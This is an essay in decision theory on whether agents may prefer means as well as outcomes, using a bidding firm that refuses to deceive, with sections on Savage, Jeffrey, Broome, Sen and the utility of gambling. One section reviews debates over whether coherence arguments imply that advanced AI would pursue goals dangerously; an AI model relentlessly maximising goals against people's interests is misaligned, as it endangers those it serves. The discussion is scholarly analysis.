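Every value for the doubtful firm is half the corresponding value for the confident one, so the two firms rank all eight bids in the same order. That order therefore can't show whether deceiving lowers a bid's value to a firm by 40 or 20. An impossible act would distinguish the firms, because the confident firm would rather win honestly in S1 alone than in S3 alone (60 against 10), while the doubtful firm would rather win in S3 (55 against 30).

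If the firm really has a preference about winning in S3, the theorist can use it as evidence. If the theorist made up the preference to complete the ranking, the measured disutility of deceit is partly made up too. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) makes a similar point about Savage's cook. He can probably imagine a good six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg, but it is a lot to ask him to take that miracle seriously enough to rank it alongside his real options.

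In their 2015 paper, Gaifman and Liu consider replacing each outcome with a sum of money of equal value, which a theorist can assign to any state without supposing anything impossible. They object that this gives up one of the attractions of Savage's theory, its ability to evaluate things other than money and goods. The loss is especially bad for an agent who cares about means. A payment of 60 may be worth as much to the firm as a contract won by deceit, but the payment involves no deceit, so a model built only from such payments cannot explain why the firm refused.

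Dreier's conclusion therefore weakens the objection without fully answering it. The firm can be consistent, but its actual choices may not determine how strong its scruple is.

### Doing without most constant acts

We can distinguish the confident firm from the doubtful one without a miracle by offering each a choice between the original honest bid and an honest wager that pays 100 if the client has already settled on another bidder. The bid is worth 60 to the confident firm and 30 to the doubtful one, while the wager is worth 10 and 55 to them, respectively. The confident firm would therefore choose the bid, and the doubtful firm would choose the wager.

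Gaifman and Liu's theorem systematically uses bets like this, built from just two constant acts. For our firm, these could be honestly receiving 100 in every state and honestly receiving nothing in every state. Bets between the two yield the firm's probabilities, and the firm never has to suppose that it wins the contract in S3.

The theorem covers only acts with finitely many outcomes, and it assigns utilities only to *feasible* outcomes, meaning those that some act yields in an event the agent doesn't treat as null. Savage resisted the restriction to finitely many outcomes because he thought an argument for it would also show that infinite sets are irrelevant to all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that his main goal was a foundation for subjective probability, a philosophical goal that requires only choices among finitely many options. These limits don't matter for a firm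 with two bids and four outcomes.

In the 2015 version, Gaifman and Liu also let an outcome's utility depend on the event in which it occurs. The probabilities might then not be unique, because Savage's uniqueness result depends on state-independent utility, as Jacques Drèze and Aumann had noted, according to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016). Gaifman and Liu keep a unique probability by assuming that each of the two constant acts has the same value in every state, which is a much weaker assumption about value than Savage's.

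The more serious limit for a preference about means is that they keep Savage's assumption that the agent can "cut and paste" acts. If *f* and *g* are acts and *E* is an event, there must also be an act that does what *f* does if *E* occurs and what *g* does otherwise. Cutting and pasting possible bids never produces a win in S3, because no possible bid wins there, but it does produce bids that are honest in one state and deceitful in another. In the bidding example, the list shrinks from 64 acts to 32 (leaving the two money acts aside), and 24 of those are still impossible.

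The derivation of utilities uses these mixed acts. To find the utility of an outcome *a*, the theorist takes an act that yields *a* in some event *A* and replaces everything outside *A* with the worse constant act. She then looks for a bet on the better constant act, with probability ρ of paying, that the agent values equally. When the value of the altered act lies between those of the two constant acts, the utility of *a* is

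$$u(a) = \frac{\rho}{P(A)}$$

For "contract won by deceit", *A* is "S1 or S2", with probability 0.9. The altered act yields a win by deceit in S1 and S2 and an honest loss, worth nothing, in S3. Our firm values this act at 0.9 × 60 = 54, the same as a 0.54 chance of 100 won honestly. If 100 won honestly has utility 1, the win by deceit has utility 0.54/0.9 = 0.6, which is correct. But the firm cannot make a bid that is a lie in S1 and S2 and honest in S3.

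We can get around this if we already know that the firm maximises expected utility. We could then offer it a deceitful bid that loses in every state, which gives the value of losing after deceit (−0.4 on this scale), and work out the value of winning by deceit from the original deceitful bid, which is worth 0.5. These are all real options, but they cannot establish that the firm maximises expected utility, which the theorem was supposed to derive from the axioms.

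So Gaifman and Liu's theorem removes the impossible wins but keeps the acts that mix honesty and deceit. It answers the omelet problem well. For an agent with preferences about means, it weakens the objection, since mixed acts are easier to imagine than a win from a client who has already chosen someone else.

### Adding conditionals

Richard Bradley's approach gives up more of Savage's framework. It builds on the theory of Richard Jeffrey, in which an agent has preferences over propositions, such as "it will rain" or "the firm submits a deceitful bid". An act is just a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition *p* is an average over the different ways *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each is given *p*:

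$$Des(p) = \sum_i Des(p_i) \cdot P(p_i \mid p)$$

A deceitful bid has a 0.9 probability of ending in a win by deceit and a 0.1 probability of ending in a loss after deceit. Its desirability is still 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × (−40) = 50, and the honest bid's is 60. The firm doesn't have to combine every outcome with every state because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey's ranking includes only propositions to which the agent gives a probability above zero. An honest win in S3 therefore never appears in the ranking.

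In exchange, Jeffrey's theory determines the agent's beliefs less precisely. Unless her preferences are unbounded, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that differ even on which of two propositions is more likely. Bradley showed in 1998 that adding conditionals to the ranking removes this ambiguity. The firm then also has preferences about propositions such as "if there is a strong rival, we win by deceit". How much it cares whether this is true depends partly on how likely it considers a strong rival, so conditionals can help reveal its probabilities, as bets do for Savage. In a 2007 paper, Bradley used broadly similar extra structure to get a result like Savage's without the rectangular field assumption.

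The counterpart of a mixed act here is "if the rivals are weak we win honestly, and if one is strong we win by deceit". The firm can't bring this about with a bid. But Jeffrey's agents also have preferences about things they can't choose, such as the weather. The firm only has to say how welcome the news would be, which it can do by imagining that someone better informed had handled the bid.

This approach accommodates an agent with preferences about means. The firm can object to deceit, have determinate probabilities and utilities, and never treat an impossible act as an option. But it needs a larger set of preferences, covering a great many conditionals, and the theory needs additional axioms about conditionals that someone might reject. Economists have mostly ignored Jeffrey's theory, perhaps because they want to infer beliefs from choices. Joyce thinks we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions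 on preference to settle a person's beliefs, and that a theorist who wants a unique probability can add conditions on belief directly. If that is right, the firm could tell us how likely it thinks a strong rival is, and Jeffrey's theory wouldn't need Bradley's conditionals.

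## Whether redescribing outcomes makes consistency trivial

If a theorist may write "by deceit" into an outcome, it is hard to see what stops her from writing in the day of the week, or the options that the agent turned down. The objection is that she can then make any choices at all look consistent:

1. Consistency conditions such as transitivity restrict how an agent treats the same outcome in different choices.
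2. If any difference between two choices may enter the description of their outcomes, the same outcome never occurs twice.
3. The theorist can then give whatever the agent picks a higher utility than whatever she turns down, and no two of these assignments can conflict.
4. So any pattern of choices maximises some utility function, and the axioms forbid nothing.

*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) quotes the psychologist Amos Tversky's warning that without constraints on how people interpret outcomes, the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". An empty theory would give no grounds for calling a firm irrational for refusing to deceive, but satisfying it would be no achievement for the firm either.

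### Three cars

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a challenge to transitivity with three cars. In a slight variation on that case, a buyer chooses car B over car A because B is faster, C over B because C is safer, and A over C because A is more beautiful. No utilities fit these choices, since B's would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, and A's higher than C's.

Now let each outcome include the car she turned down:

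| Choice | She picks | Utility | She turns down | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B, when A was the alternative | 1 | A, when B was the alternative | 0 |
| B or C | C, when B was the alternative | 1 | B, when C was the alternative | 0 |
| A or C | A, when C was the alternative | 1 | C, when A was the alternative | 0 |

Redescribing the three cars as six outcomes removes the cycle. The redescription doesn't depend on the buyer's reasons, and would work just as well if she had tossed a coin each time.

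If outcomes are just cars, the choices between pairs of three cars can go eight ways, and transitivity rules out two of them, the two cycles. With ten cars there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possible patterns of choice, of which only 3.6 million, or roughly one in ten million, fit a single ranking of the cars. If each outcome also includes the alternative that was available, transitivity rules out none of the 35 trillion patterns.

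### The guest who leaves the last apple

Some redescriptions look much more reasonable than this one. In Sen's best-known example, a polite dinner guest takes an apple when the bowl holds two but takes nothing when it holds only one, because taking the last apple would be rude.

Call taking nothing *x*, taking a particular apple *y*, and taking the other apple *z*. The guest chooses *y* from the menu {*x*, *y*, *z*} and *x* from the menu {*x*, *y*}. This violates a condition that Sen called property α. If *C*(*A*) is the set of options that an agent would choose from menu *A*, then

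$$\text{if } B \subseteq A,\ y \in B \text{ and } y \in C(A), \text{ then } y \in C(B)$$

In other words, an option that she would choose from a large menu must still be one she would choose when other options are removed. Baccelli and Mongin point out that this is more basic than transitivity. If the guest were picking the best option by some ranking of *x*, *y* and *z*, even an intransitive one, an apple that beat both alternatives would still beat the one that remained. So she cannot be maximising any ranking of these options.

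Redescribing the outcomes gives a ranking that fits both of the guest's choices. Suppose she ranks "an apple, with one left for others" first, "nothing" second and "the last apple" third. She then chooses the best outcome available from each bowl. Her choices no longer violate property α, because the smaller menu contains "the last apple", which was not on the larger one.

The guest's ranking and the car buyer's table both rely on redescribing outcomes, but we can also use the guest's ranking to predict what she will do with a bowl of seven apples or the last biscuit on a plate. The car buyer's table only lists choices the buyer has already made.

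A menu can also matter because of what it reveals. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea when the alternative is staying at home, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Baccelli and Mongin describe a model by the economist Walter Bossert in which "going for tea" is initially an uncertain option, because it might mean tea in a house where people take cocaine or in one where they don't. The person learns which from the offer of cocaine. Like the guest, she violates property α, but she has learned something about where she would be having tea, while the guest learns nothing new about the apple.

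### Which differences may count

Comparing the honest firm with one that has a more arbitrary dislike tests the proposed limits on redescription. The Tuesday firm doesn't mind lying but dislikes winning a contract on a Tuesday, although nothing else depends on the day. Suppose the client announces its decision on a Tuesday in S2, where the strong rival makes the client hesitate, and on a Monday in S1 and S3. The Tuesday firm values a Monday win at 100, a loss at 0 and a Tuesday win at −20. Its deceitful bid is then worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × (−20) = 54, and its honest bid is worth 60.

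So the Tuesday firm bids honestly too. Once the day is included in the description of outcomes, the firm satisfies Savage's axioms, just as the honest firm does once deceit is included. If the theory has any content, one would hope to use it to distinguish the two firms, or at least to explain why they should be treated alike.

Broome counts two outcomes as different only when a difference between them "makes it rational" to prefer one to the other. He called this individuation by justifiers. An honest win and a deceitful one are different outcomes because it is rational to prefer the honest one, but the same win on a Monday or a Tuesday is one outcome because it is not rational to care about the day. The Tuesday firm is therefore turning down a better chance of something it wants, which violates the axioms. This conclusion would change if the firm's owners kept Tuesdays holy, because the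 day's significance could then justify caring about it.

Broome also had another way to get this result. As Thoma explains, a theorist can describe outcomes as finely as she likes if she adds *rational requirements of indifference*, which forbid a strict preference between outcomes that don't differ in any way worth caring about. For the cars, let *a*₁ be "A, when B was the alternative" and *a*₂ be "A, when C was the alternative". If we carry the buyer's comparisons over to these outcomes, she ranks

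$$a_1 \prec b \prec c \prec a_2$$

By transitivity, she must prefer *a*₂ to *a*₁. If rationality requires her to be indifferent between them, her preferences are again inconsistent. The polite guest avoids this inconsistency because it is reasonable to care whether one has taken the last apple.

Dreier would instead use the agent's actual preferences, counting two outcomes as different if the agent prefers one to the other in some circumstances. This rule treats "won by deceit" and "won on a Tuesday" the same way, since each is a separate outcome only for a firm that minds it.

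Dreier rejects Broome's rule because a good justification for a choice may have nothing to do with why the agent made it. Suppose a firm with no scruples submits an honest bid because a manager misread the table of probabilities. Honesty would have been a good reason for that bid, but it wasn't the firm's reason. Describing the outcomes as if it had been would hide the mistake.

Philip Pettit's rule is similar to Dreier's but starts from the qualities of outcomes. Two outcomes differ if the agent cares about a quality that only one of them has, and this caring must consist in something more than a preference between the outcomes. The honest firm passes easily if it values honesty in its dealings generally. The Tuesday firm passes only if it has some attitude to Tuesdays, beyond the ranking itself, that explains why it ranks one win below the other. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's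 rule is independent of Dreier's, because the qualities an agent cares about are her reasons for her preferences, so a theorist who correctly identifies either the qualities or the reasons should reach the same description.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List built a theory of choice on qualities of this kind. In their reason-based theory, an option has many properties in a given context, only some of which motivate the agent. She ranks options by their bundles of motivating properties and is indifferent between options with the same bundle. For the guest, the motivating properties could be "I get an apple" and "I take the last one". She ranks the bundle containing only the apple above the empty bundle, and the empty bundle above the one containing both. The motivating properties include "by deceit" for the honest firm and "on a Tuesday" for the Tuesday firm.

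This theory doesn't settle whether it is reasonable to care about Tuesdays either, but it does distinguish the guest from the car buyer. The same properties motivate the guest at every bowl, and one of them concerns what is left in the bowl. The properties that motivate the buyer change from speed to safety to beauty as the pair of cars changes. Dietrich and List allow both kinds of dependence on context. But if a theorist may change the motivating properties freely between choices, almost any behaviour will again fit the theory, so it restricts behaviour mainly when those properties stay fixed.

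### The price of Broome's rule

Broome's rule requires a view about which preferences are rational in themselves. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish a thin notion of rationality, which requires only that an agent's preferences cohere given her desires and beliefs, from a thick one, which also requires those desires and beliefs to be justified. Under the thin notion, it is enough that the guest's choices fit a norm of politeness. Under the thick notion, we must also judge whether politeness was appropriate at this dinner, and perhaps whether it is a good institution at all. Baccelli and Mongin find Broome's wording ambiguous between the two, but his rule needs the thick notion to exclude the Tuesday firm, because the firm's preferences are coherent.

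Most decision theory uses only the thin notion, following David Hume, who held that we can use reason to work out how to satisfy our desires but not to condemn our ultimate ends. A Humean will therefore deny that minding Tuesdays is irrational.

Broome's rule creates a bigger problem for the honest firm than it may appear to, because it makes the firm's consistency depend on a disputed question in ethics. Under expected utility theory as usually understood, nobody can object to the firm's dislike of deceit on the ground that it is odd, but Broome's rule allows that objection. A critic who thinks that deceit is bad only because of its effects may argue that, when the effects are the same, the firm has no reason to prefer winning honestly. If she is right, "won by deceit" and "won honestly" are the same outcome, and the honest firm is as irrational as the Tuesday firm.

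Broome thought that Humeans who want to keep transitivity must accept that rationality requires indifference between some outcomes. Otherwise, an agent can escape every charge of inconsistency by claiming to care about some tiny difference between outcomes.

The Humean can reply that people may claim to care about a difference without actually caring about it. Suppose we ask the car buyer whether it matters to her that the alternative to A was C rather than B. If she says that car A is the same to her either way, her preferences are inconsistent by her own account, and nobody has had to decide what is worth caring about. If it does matter to her, she is unusual but consistent. On this view, transitivity still constrains people's choices, because most people don't have the strange extra preferences that would make intransitive choices consistent.

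This reply also has a drawback, since choices alone can no longer prove anyone inconsistent. Dreier accepts this and proposes asking the agent how she distinguishes outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin think that this works for the guest but not for complicated cases, where an agent may not understand the theorist's distinctions. They add that an agent can recognise a distinction without caring about it, and so a guest may knowingly take the last apple. On balance they favour Dreier's rule. When there is no evidence of what the agent cares about, they would use Broome's instead and charitably assume that she has the preference that makes sense of her choice.

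A preference about means is easier to check than the buyer's excuse. Nobody can offer her a choice between "A, when B was the alternative" and "A, when C was the alternative", because the two never appear on the same menu. But someone can offer the firm an honest and a deceitful bid that win in the same states, and see which it submits. The client could also let the Tuesday firm pick the day of the announcement. If that firm keeps choosing Monday, and would pay a little for it, a Humean has good evidence that it minds Tuesdays and should count it as consistent.

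That result seems acceptable. On the Humean reply, we can count the honest firm as consistent without first settling whether deceit is bad in itself. The only drawback is that we must also count a firm with a pointless dislike as consistent. Broome's rule is more useful to someone who wants to use decision theory to criticise pointless dislikes.

### What a fixed description still rules out

The objection depends on outcomes never recurring, but the firm can win by deceit on more than one bid. If its outcomes are an honest win, a win by deceit, an honest loss and a loss after deceit, the same four utilities have to fit every bid it makes.

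Suppose the firm refuses to lie when a lie would raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9. For another contract, of the same value, it lies to raise its chance from 0.6 to 0.7. Let *w* be the utility of a win by deceit and *l* the utility of a loss after deceit, with an honest win worth 100 and an honest loss worth 0. The refusal requires

$$0.9w + 0.1l < 60$$

and the lie requires

$$0.7w + 0.3l > 60$$

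If the firm would rather win than lose once it has lied, *w* is greater than *l*, and the two conditions cannot both hold. The firm's preferences are then inconsistent even though the descriptions of its outcomes include deceit. A theorist could make them consistent by distinguishing "won by a lie that added 0.3" from "won by a lie that added 0.1", but she would have to explain why anyone would object more to the more useful lie.

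Baccelli and Mongin have a different objection, which applies even to well-motivated redescriptions. Property α doesn't explain why the polite guest leaves the last apple. After the redescription, neither menu contains the other, so property α doesn't constrain her two choices. Baccelli and Mongin would like a principle of rationality to imply the puzzling choice, given the agent's other preferences, but property α only permits it.

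One attempt to keep consistency from becoming trivial uses a model by Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, in which a norm, much like a side constraint, removes forbidden options from each menu and the agent chooses from the rest. A revised property α then applies only to permissible options. But when one apple is left, the norm forbids taking it, so the revised condition doesn't constrain choices about the apple either. Similarly, once the descriptions of the firm's outcomes mention deceit, the sure-thing principle (P2) doesn't constrain the firm's choice between an honest bid and a deceitful one.

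Redescriptions can also fail when someone works them out in full. The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous pair of choices in which the prizes, in millions of francs, depend on which of 100 numbered balls comes out of an urn:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet P1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bet Q1 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Bet P2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Bet Q2 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

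Allais thought it reasonable to choose P1 over Q1 and Q2 over P2. This violates the sure-thing principle, because the two choices differ only in the prize that both bets in each pair pay on balls 12 to 100. A common defence of these preferences is to describe the outcome of Q1 on ball 11 as "nothing, with regret", since the agent gave up a certain 100, and the outcome of Q2 on ball 11 as "nothing, without regret".

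Baccelli and Mongin object that this defence counts regret only where it helps. Someone who picked P1 and sees ball 5 has missed out on 500 and should feel regret as well. If regret comes from comparing the two bets on the ball that was drawn, the regrets are the same in both choices, so an agent who picks P1 to avoid regret must also pick P2, and regret can't produce Allais's choices. Disappointment instead compares a prize with what the same bet pays on other balls. Q1 pays 139 on average and Q2 only 50, so getting nothing is more disappointing after Q1. A theory of disappointment can therefore produce Allais's choices, but only by violating the sure-thing principle.

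The same test should apply to a preference about means. A theorist who penalized deceit only in S2, where the lie changes the result, would repeat the mistake about regret. The honest firm subtracts 40 from the value of every outcome of a deceitful bid, including the loss in S3, where the lie makes no difference.

Changing the rule of choice avoids the question of how to describe outcomes. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) models an agent as a function that takes the whole mapping from actions to outcomes and returns the outcomes the agent considers good. Such an agent can choose 100 when the action that yields it is legal and a smaller sum when that action is illicit, even if the same sums are available both times. However, the paper allows almost any function, so the freedom that worried Tversky has only moved from the outcomes to the rule. The philosopher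 Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the expected utility rule and restrict the utility function, though he concedes that changing the rule may be more convenient for modelling regret.

### Utility functions over whole histories

Writers on artificial intelligence have had much the same debate about *coherence arguments*, which aim to show that anyone who departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and certainly does better in at least one situation. Some people infer from these arguments that a highly intelligent machine would maximise expected utility and would therefore pursue its goals dangerously.

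The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, accepts that a machine much smarter than us would look coherent to us. But he denies that anything follows about its goals. Take any policy, which specifies what the machine does after every possible history *h* of observations and actions, and define

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

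The machine earns 1 at every step by following its policy and would earn less by doing anything else. A robot that only twitches at random intervals maximises the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. This is the car buyer's table extended to an entire life. (There is a small gap in the construction, since a machine could gain by departing from its policy once if that kept it running longer. A theorist can close the gap by awarding nothing after the first departure.)

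Shah considers whether this would leave the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives expected utility from preferences over lotteries with known probabilities, without any content. Most of its axioms concern lotteries. In a world without chance, they require only transitive preferences over outcomes, and a theorist can meet that requirement by ranking the history that the machine chose above the others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that coherence excludes no behaviour. Shah, however, is arguing only against the claim that intelligence by itself implies goals. He treats the claim that people are likely to build machines with goals as a separate matter.

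According to *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection. A utility function is informative when it predicts a system's behaviour more briefly than a mechanical description of the system would. The twitching robot's utility function is not informative because it has to list the twitches.

A machine that faces 1,000 yes-or-no decisions can behave in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways. Only 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions are exactly 100 binary digits long, so utility functions with descriptions of that length can pick out at most one pattern of behaviour in every 2⁹⁰⁰. The claim that a machine maximises a simple utility function therefore rules out almost all possible behaviour, even though every pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function.

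Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argues that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, which she defines as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Whether that force would work against a dislike of deceit depends on whether an outcome includes how it was obtained. Suppose an agent turns down a better chance of winning a contract because it would have to lie. The agent is not goal-directed if the favoured outcome is "contract won", but it may well be if the favoured outcome is "contract won honestly".

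Simplicity does not settle this either, because a utility function that subtracts 40 for every lie is about as short as one that counts only contracts, or one that subtracts 40 for every Tuesday. Requiring short descriptions rules out the twitching robot but neither of the firms. It also makes the verdict depend on the language used, since "lie" is a single word in English but would take a very long definition in terms of sounds and movements.

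## Giving acts a value of their own, and measuring it

The firm could put a value on the act of deceiving instead of counting deceit as part of the outcome. Jeffrey's theory allows a version of this, because its agents rank acts alongside everything else they care about. A simpler model adds the act's own value to the expected utility of its consequences.

### Deceiving as a proposition

For Jeffrey, "we bid deceitfully" is a proposition like any other. Call it *D*. Its desirability was 50 when the firm divided it into winning by deceit and losing after deceit, and dividing it by states gives the same answer:

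$$Des(D) = \sum_i Des(D \wedge S_i) \cdot P(S_i \mid D) = 60(0.6) + 60(0.3) - 40(0.1) = 50$$

Every term in the sum is a way of bidding deceitfully, so the lie is already part of each one and no impossible act is needed. (The theory doesn't help against the Tuesday firm, though. A Jeffrey agent can dislike winning on a Tuesday as easily as winning by deceit.)

Savage could not treat winning and losing as states, but Jeffrey can divide *D* into cases of winning and losing because his probabilities are conditional on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this lets an agent describe her decision as she sees it, and that it is also why Jeffrey's axioms do not include the sure-thing principle (P2).

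His main axiom, Averaging, is weaker. If two propositions cannot both be true, then "one or the other" cannot be better than both or worse than both. A second axiom, Impartiality, concerns two equally desirable propositions, *p* and *q*, and a third, *r*, that is better than either and incompatible with both. If the agent is indifferent between "*p* or *r*" and "*q* or *r*", she must consider *p* and *q* equally probable, since otherwise she would prefer the pair in which *r* was more likely to be true. Impartiality requires her to remain indifferent whichever *r* we use. Jeffrey admitted that he included this axiom "because we need it".

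Because of Averaging, the firm cannot consider deceiving worse than every way it might turn out. If the firm objects to deceiving, it must assign lower desirability to "we deceive and win" and "we deceive and lose", which in turn lowers the desirability of *D*. Jeffrey's ranking therefore includes the act itself, but the act's value is not separate from the value of its results.

Conditional probabilities can also give the firm a reason to avoid deceit that isn't an objection to deceit itself. Suppose the firm believes that only badly run firms lie. A deceitful bid would then be evidence that it is badly run, so Jeffrey's formula lowers the desirability of *D*, even though lying would not make the firm any worse run. To find a preference about means in a Jeffrey ranking, one has to hold this kind of evidence fixed, along with the consequences.

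### Two firms with one ranking

Without Savage's impossible acts, it is harder to recover the firm's beliefs and values from its preferences. Suppose the firm thinks it will bid honestly with probability 0.8. The figures already given then determine the first two columns of the table. To get the other two, multiply the probability of each proposition *X* by 0.008 · *Des*(*X*) + 0.536, and replace its desirability with

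$$Des'(X) = \frac{1.336 \cdot Des(X)}{0.008 \cdot Des(X) + 0.536}$$

| | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won honestly | 0.48 | 100 | 0.641 | 100 |
| Lost honestly | 0.32 | 0 | 0.172 | 0 |
| Won by deceit | 0.18 | 60 | 0.183 | 78.9 |
| Lost after deceit | 0.02 | −40 | 0.004 | −247 |

The new probabilities still add up to 1, and the new desirabilities keep the same order as the old ones, both for the four outcomes and for any combination of them, such as "we win, by whatever means". The honest bid is now worth 78.9 and the deceitful bid 71.4, so the firm still bids honestly.

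But the two versions of the firm differ in both beliefs and values. The first thinks it more likely to lose honestly than to win by deceit, and the second thinks the reverse. The first subtracts 40 for deceit whether it wins or loses, while the second subtracts about 21 from a win and 247 from a loss. The ranking fits both descriptions equally well, so Jeffrey's theory can represent the firm's scruple but can't determine its size. (The construction works only if the multiplier stays positive, so it fails for an agent with unbounded preferences.) The remedy is either Bradley's conditionals or Joyce's extra conditions on belief, both described earlier.

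### Predicting one's own choice

The 0.8 in this example is a probability the firm assigns to its own choice. It does not affect the comparison between the two bids, which depends only on what is likely given each bid. But Jeffrey's agents also rank propositions such as "we submit a bid". The desirability of that proposition is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58, which depends on how likely the firm is to lie.

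The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that an agent who is still deliberating cannot have such probabilities. Part of his case concerns bets. Suppose someone offers the firm a ticket that pays a prize if it bids deceitfully. The honest bid is worth 10 more than the deceitful one, so the firm will buy the ticket, and then lie, whenever the prize exceeds the price by more than 10. It refuses a ticket that costs 1 and pays 10, which would normally suggest that it thinks deceit less than 10 percent likely. It buys one that costs 89 and pays 100, which would suggest a probability above 89 percent. The firm's willingness to bet depends on the net gain, not on how likely it thought a lie was. Levi also thought that an agent who had already ruled out an option could no longer treat it as something to choose.

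Joyce, in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002), replied that the problem is using bets to measure belief, because a ticket that gives the firm a new reason to lie is a poor way to find out what it expected to do beforehand. He agreed that beliefs about one's own acts do not help to justify a choice, but thought that they are part of how an agent makes one, since deciding to bid honestly involves coming to believe that one will. Włodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), also concluded that the arguments do not show that deliberation rules out predicting one's own acts.

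These replies seem right about ordinary uncertainty, but a firm with strong principles has a further difficulty. Jeffrey's theory ranks only propositions to which the agent gives a positive probability. If the firm is certain that it will never lie, its ranking leaves out "we bid deceitfully", and the firm can no longer say that it prefers the honest bid. To say so, it has to allow some small chance that it will lie.

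### A separate term for the act

The additive model generalises the cost *c* from the original bidding example. Outcomes stay coarse, and each act *A* has a value *w*(*A*) of its own:

$$V(A) = w(A) + \sum_j p(S_j) \cdot u(O_j)$$

If *w* is −40 for a deceitful bid and 0 for an honest one, the two bids are again worth 50 and 60. Probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting 40 from an act's value has the same effect as subtracting 40 from the value of each of its possible outcomes. The additive model therefore gives the same answers for real bids as the fine outcomes did.

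The model cannot represent some firms' preferences. If deceiving carries a fixed penalty, a lie is worth telling only when it raises the chance of winning by at least a fixed amount. Suppose instead that a firm minds only *winning* by deceit, and subtracts 40 from the 100 that a win is otherwise worth. It is indifferent between an honest bid that wins with probability 0.3 and a deceitful one that wins with probability 0.5, and also between an honest bid at 0.54 and a deceitful one at 0.9. The required increase is 0.2 in the first comparison and 0.36 in the second, so no single value for the act of deceiving fits both, and the firm's objection has to be counted as part of the outcome.

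*A Process Approach to the Utility for Gambling* (Le Menestrel, 2001) proposes a looser model that accommodates both firms. An agent chooses a behaviour, which consists of a process and its consequence. A consequence is a probability distribution over results. The agent ranks processes, consequences and behaviours separately, but only the ranking of behaviours can be observed in its choices. The ranking of consequences obeys expected utility theory. A single axiom connects the three rankings by requiring that if one behaviour has at least as good a process and at least as good a consequence as another, the agent ranks the first behaviour at least as high as the second.

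This is enough to reveal some preferences about means. When the firm chooses an honest 60 percent chance over a deceitful 90 percent chance, it takes the worse consequence, so it must prefer the honest process. If it had lied, we could not tell whether it had weak scruples or none. The model cannot supply a figure such as 40. Le Menestrel's rankings of processes are only ordinal, because measuring processes and consequences on a common scale would require combining them freely, and some cannot be combined. Honest and deceitful bids can be combined with a wide range of chances of winning, so that obstacle is smaller for the firm.

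The connecting axiom is also so weak that the worry about triviality returns. If a theorist treats every option as a different process, she can rank the processes in whatever order the agent chooses the options, and the axiom then holds automatically. Le Menestrel avoids this in his main application by sorting processes into two kinds. For the firm, sorting them into "honest" and "deceitful" would also avoid the problem, provided the theorist settles on these categories before looking at the choices.

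### The utility of gambling

Those two kinds of process are gambling and not gambling. Economists call a liking or dislike of risk itself, apart from the prizes, "the utility of gambling", and they have studied it longer than almost any other preference about means. Le Menestrel takes an example from the economist Jacob Marschak, in which a mountaineer who enjoys danger prefers a climb with a 95 percent chance of survival to one with an 80 percent or a 100 percent chance. Marschak called this irrational. In Le Menestrel's model, the climber ranks the consequences in the usual order, with certain survival first, but chooses the 95 percent route because part of his enjoyment comes from the risk.

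It is tempting to treat this preference like the firm's and write "after gambling" into the outcomes. Le Menestrel shows why that fails, using a version of Allais's choices. Suppose someone prefers a 10 percent chance of 5 million to an 11 percent chance of 1 million. Label every outcome with *G*, for gambling. Expected utility theory lets us rearrange the resulting inequality into

$$0.10\,u(G, 5\text{M}) + 0.89\,u(G, 1\text{M}) + 0.01\,u(G, 0) > 1 \cdot u(G, 1\text{M})$$

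The right-hand side describes getting 1 million for certain by gambling. Such an option is logically impossible, so it is a more serious problem than Savage's six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg, which is only physically impossible.

So Le Menestrel leaves gambling out of the consequences. If the same person turns down the gamble on the left for a sure million, she reveals a dislike of gambling, because her first choice showed that she prefers the gamble's consequence. The explanation can be tested, since it implies that someone who takes the sure million must also take any larger sure sum offered instead.

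Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, represent the preference in the utilities instead. They begin with the most general version, in which an agent compares a sure outcome with a gamble and may subtract any penalty that depends on the pair. This version fits every pattern of choice, even intransitive ones, because a theorist can set the penalty after seeing the choice. They therefore restrict it so that an agent evaluates each gamble by its expected utility, using a function *u*, and each sure outcome by a separate function *v*. The difference between *u* and *v* is the utility or disutility of gambling.

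Diecidue and colleagues prove that preferences fit this model exactly when they satisfy three conditions. The agent must have a complete and transitive ranking, and a technical continuity condition must hold. The third condition is a restricted form of independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves the preference between them unchanged. The restricted form applies only when every option involved is risky. The model therefore drops independence where sure things are involved, but keeps the rest of expected utility theory.

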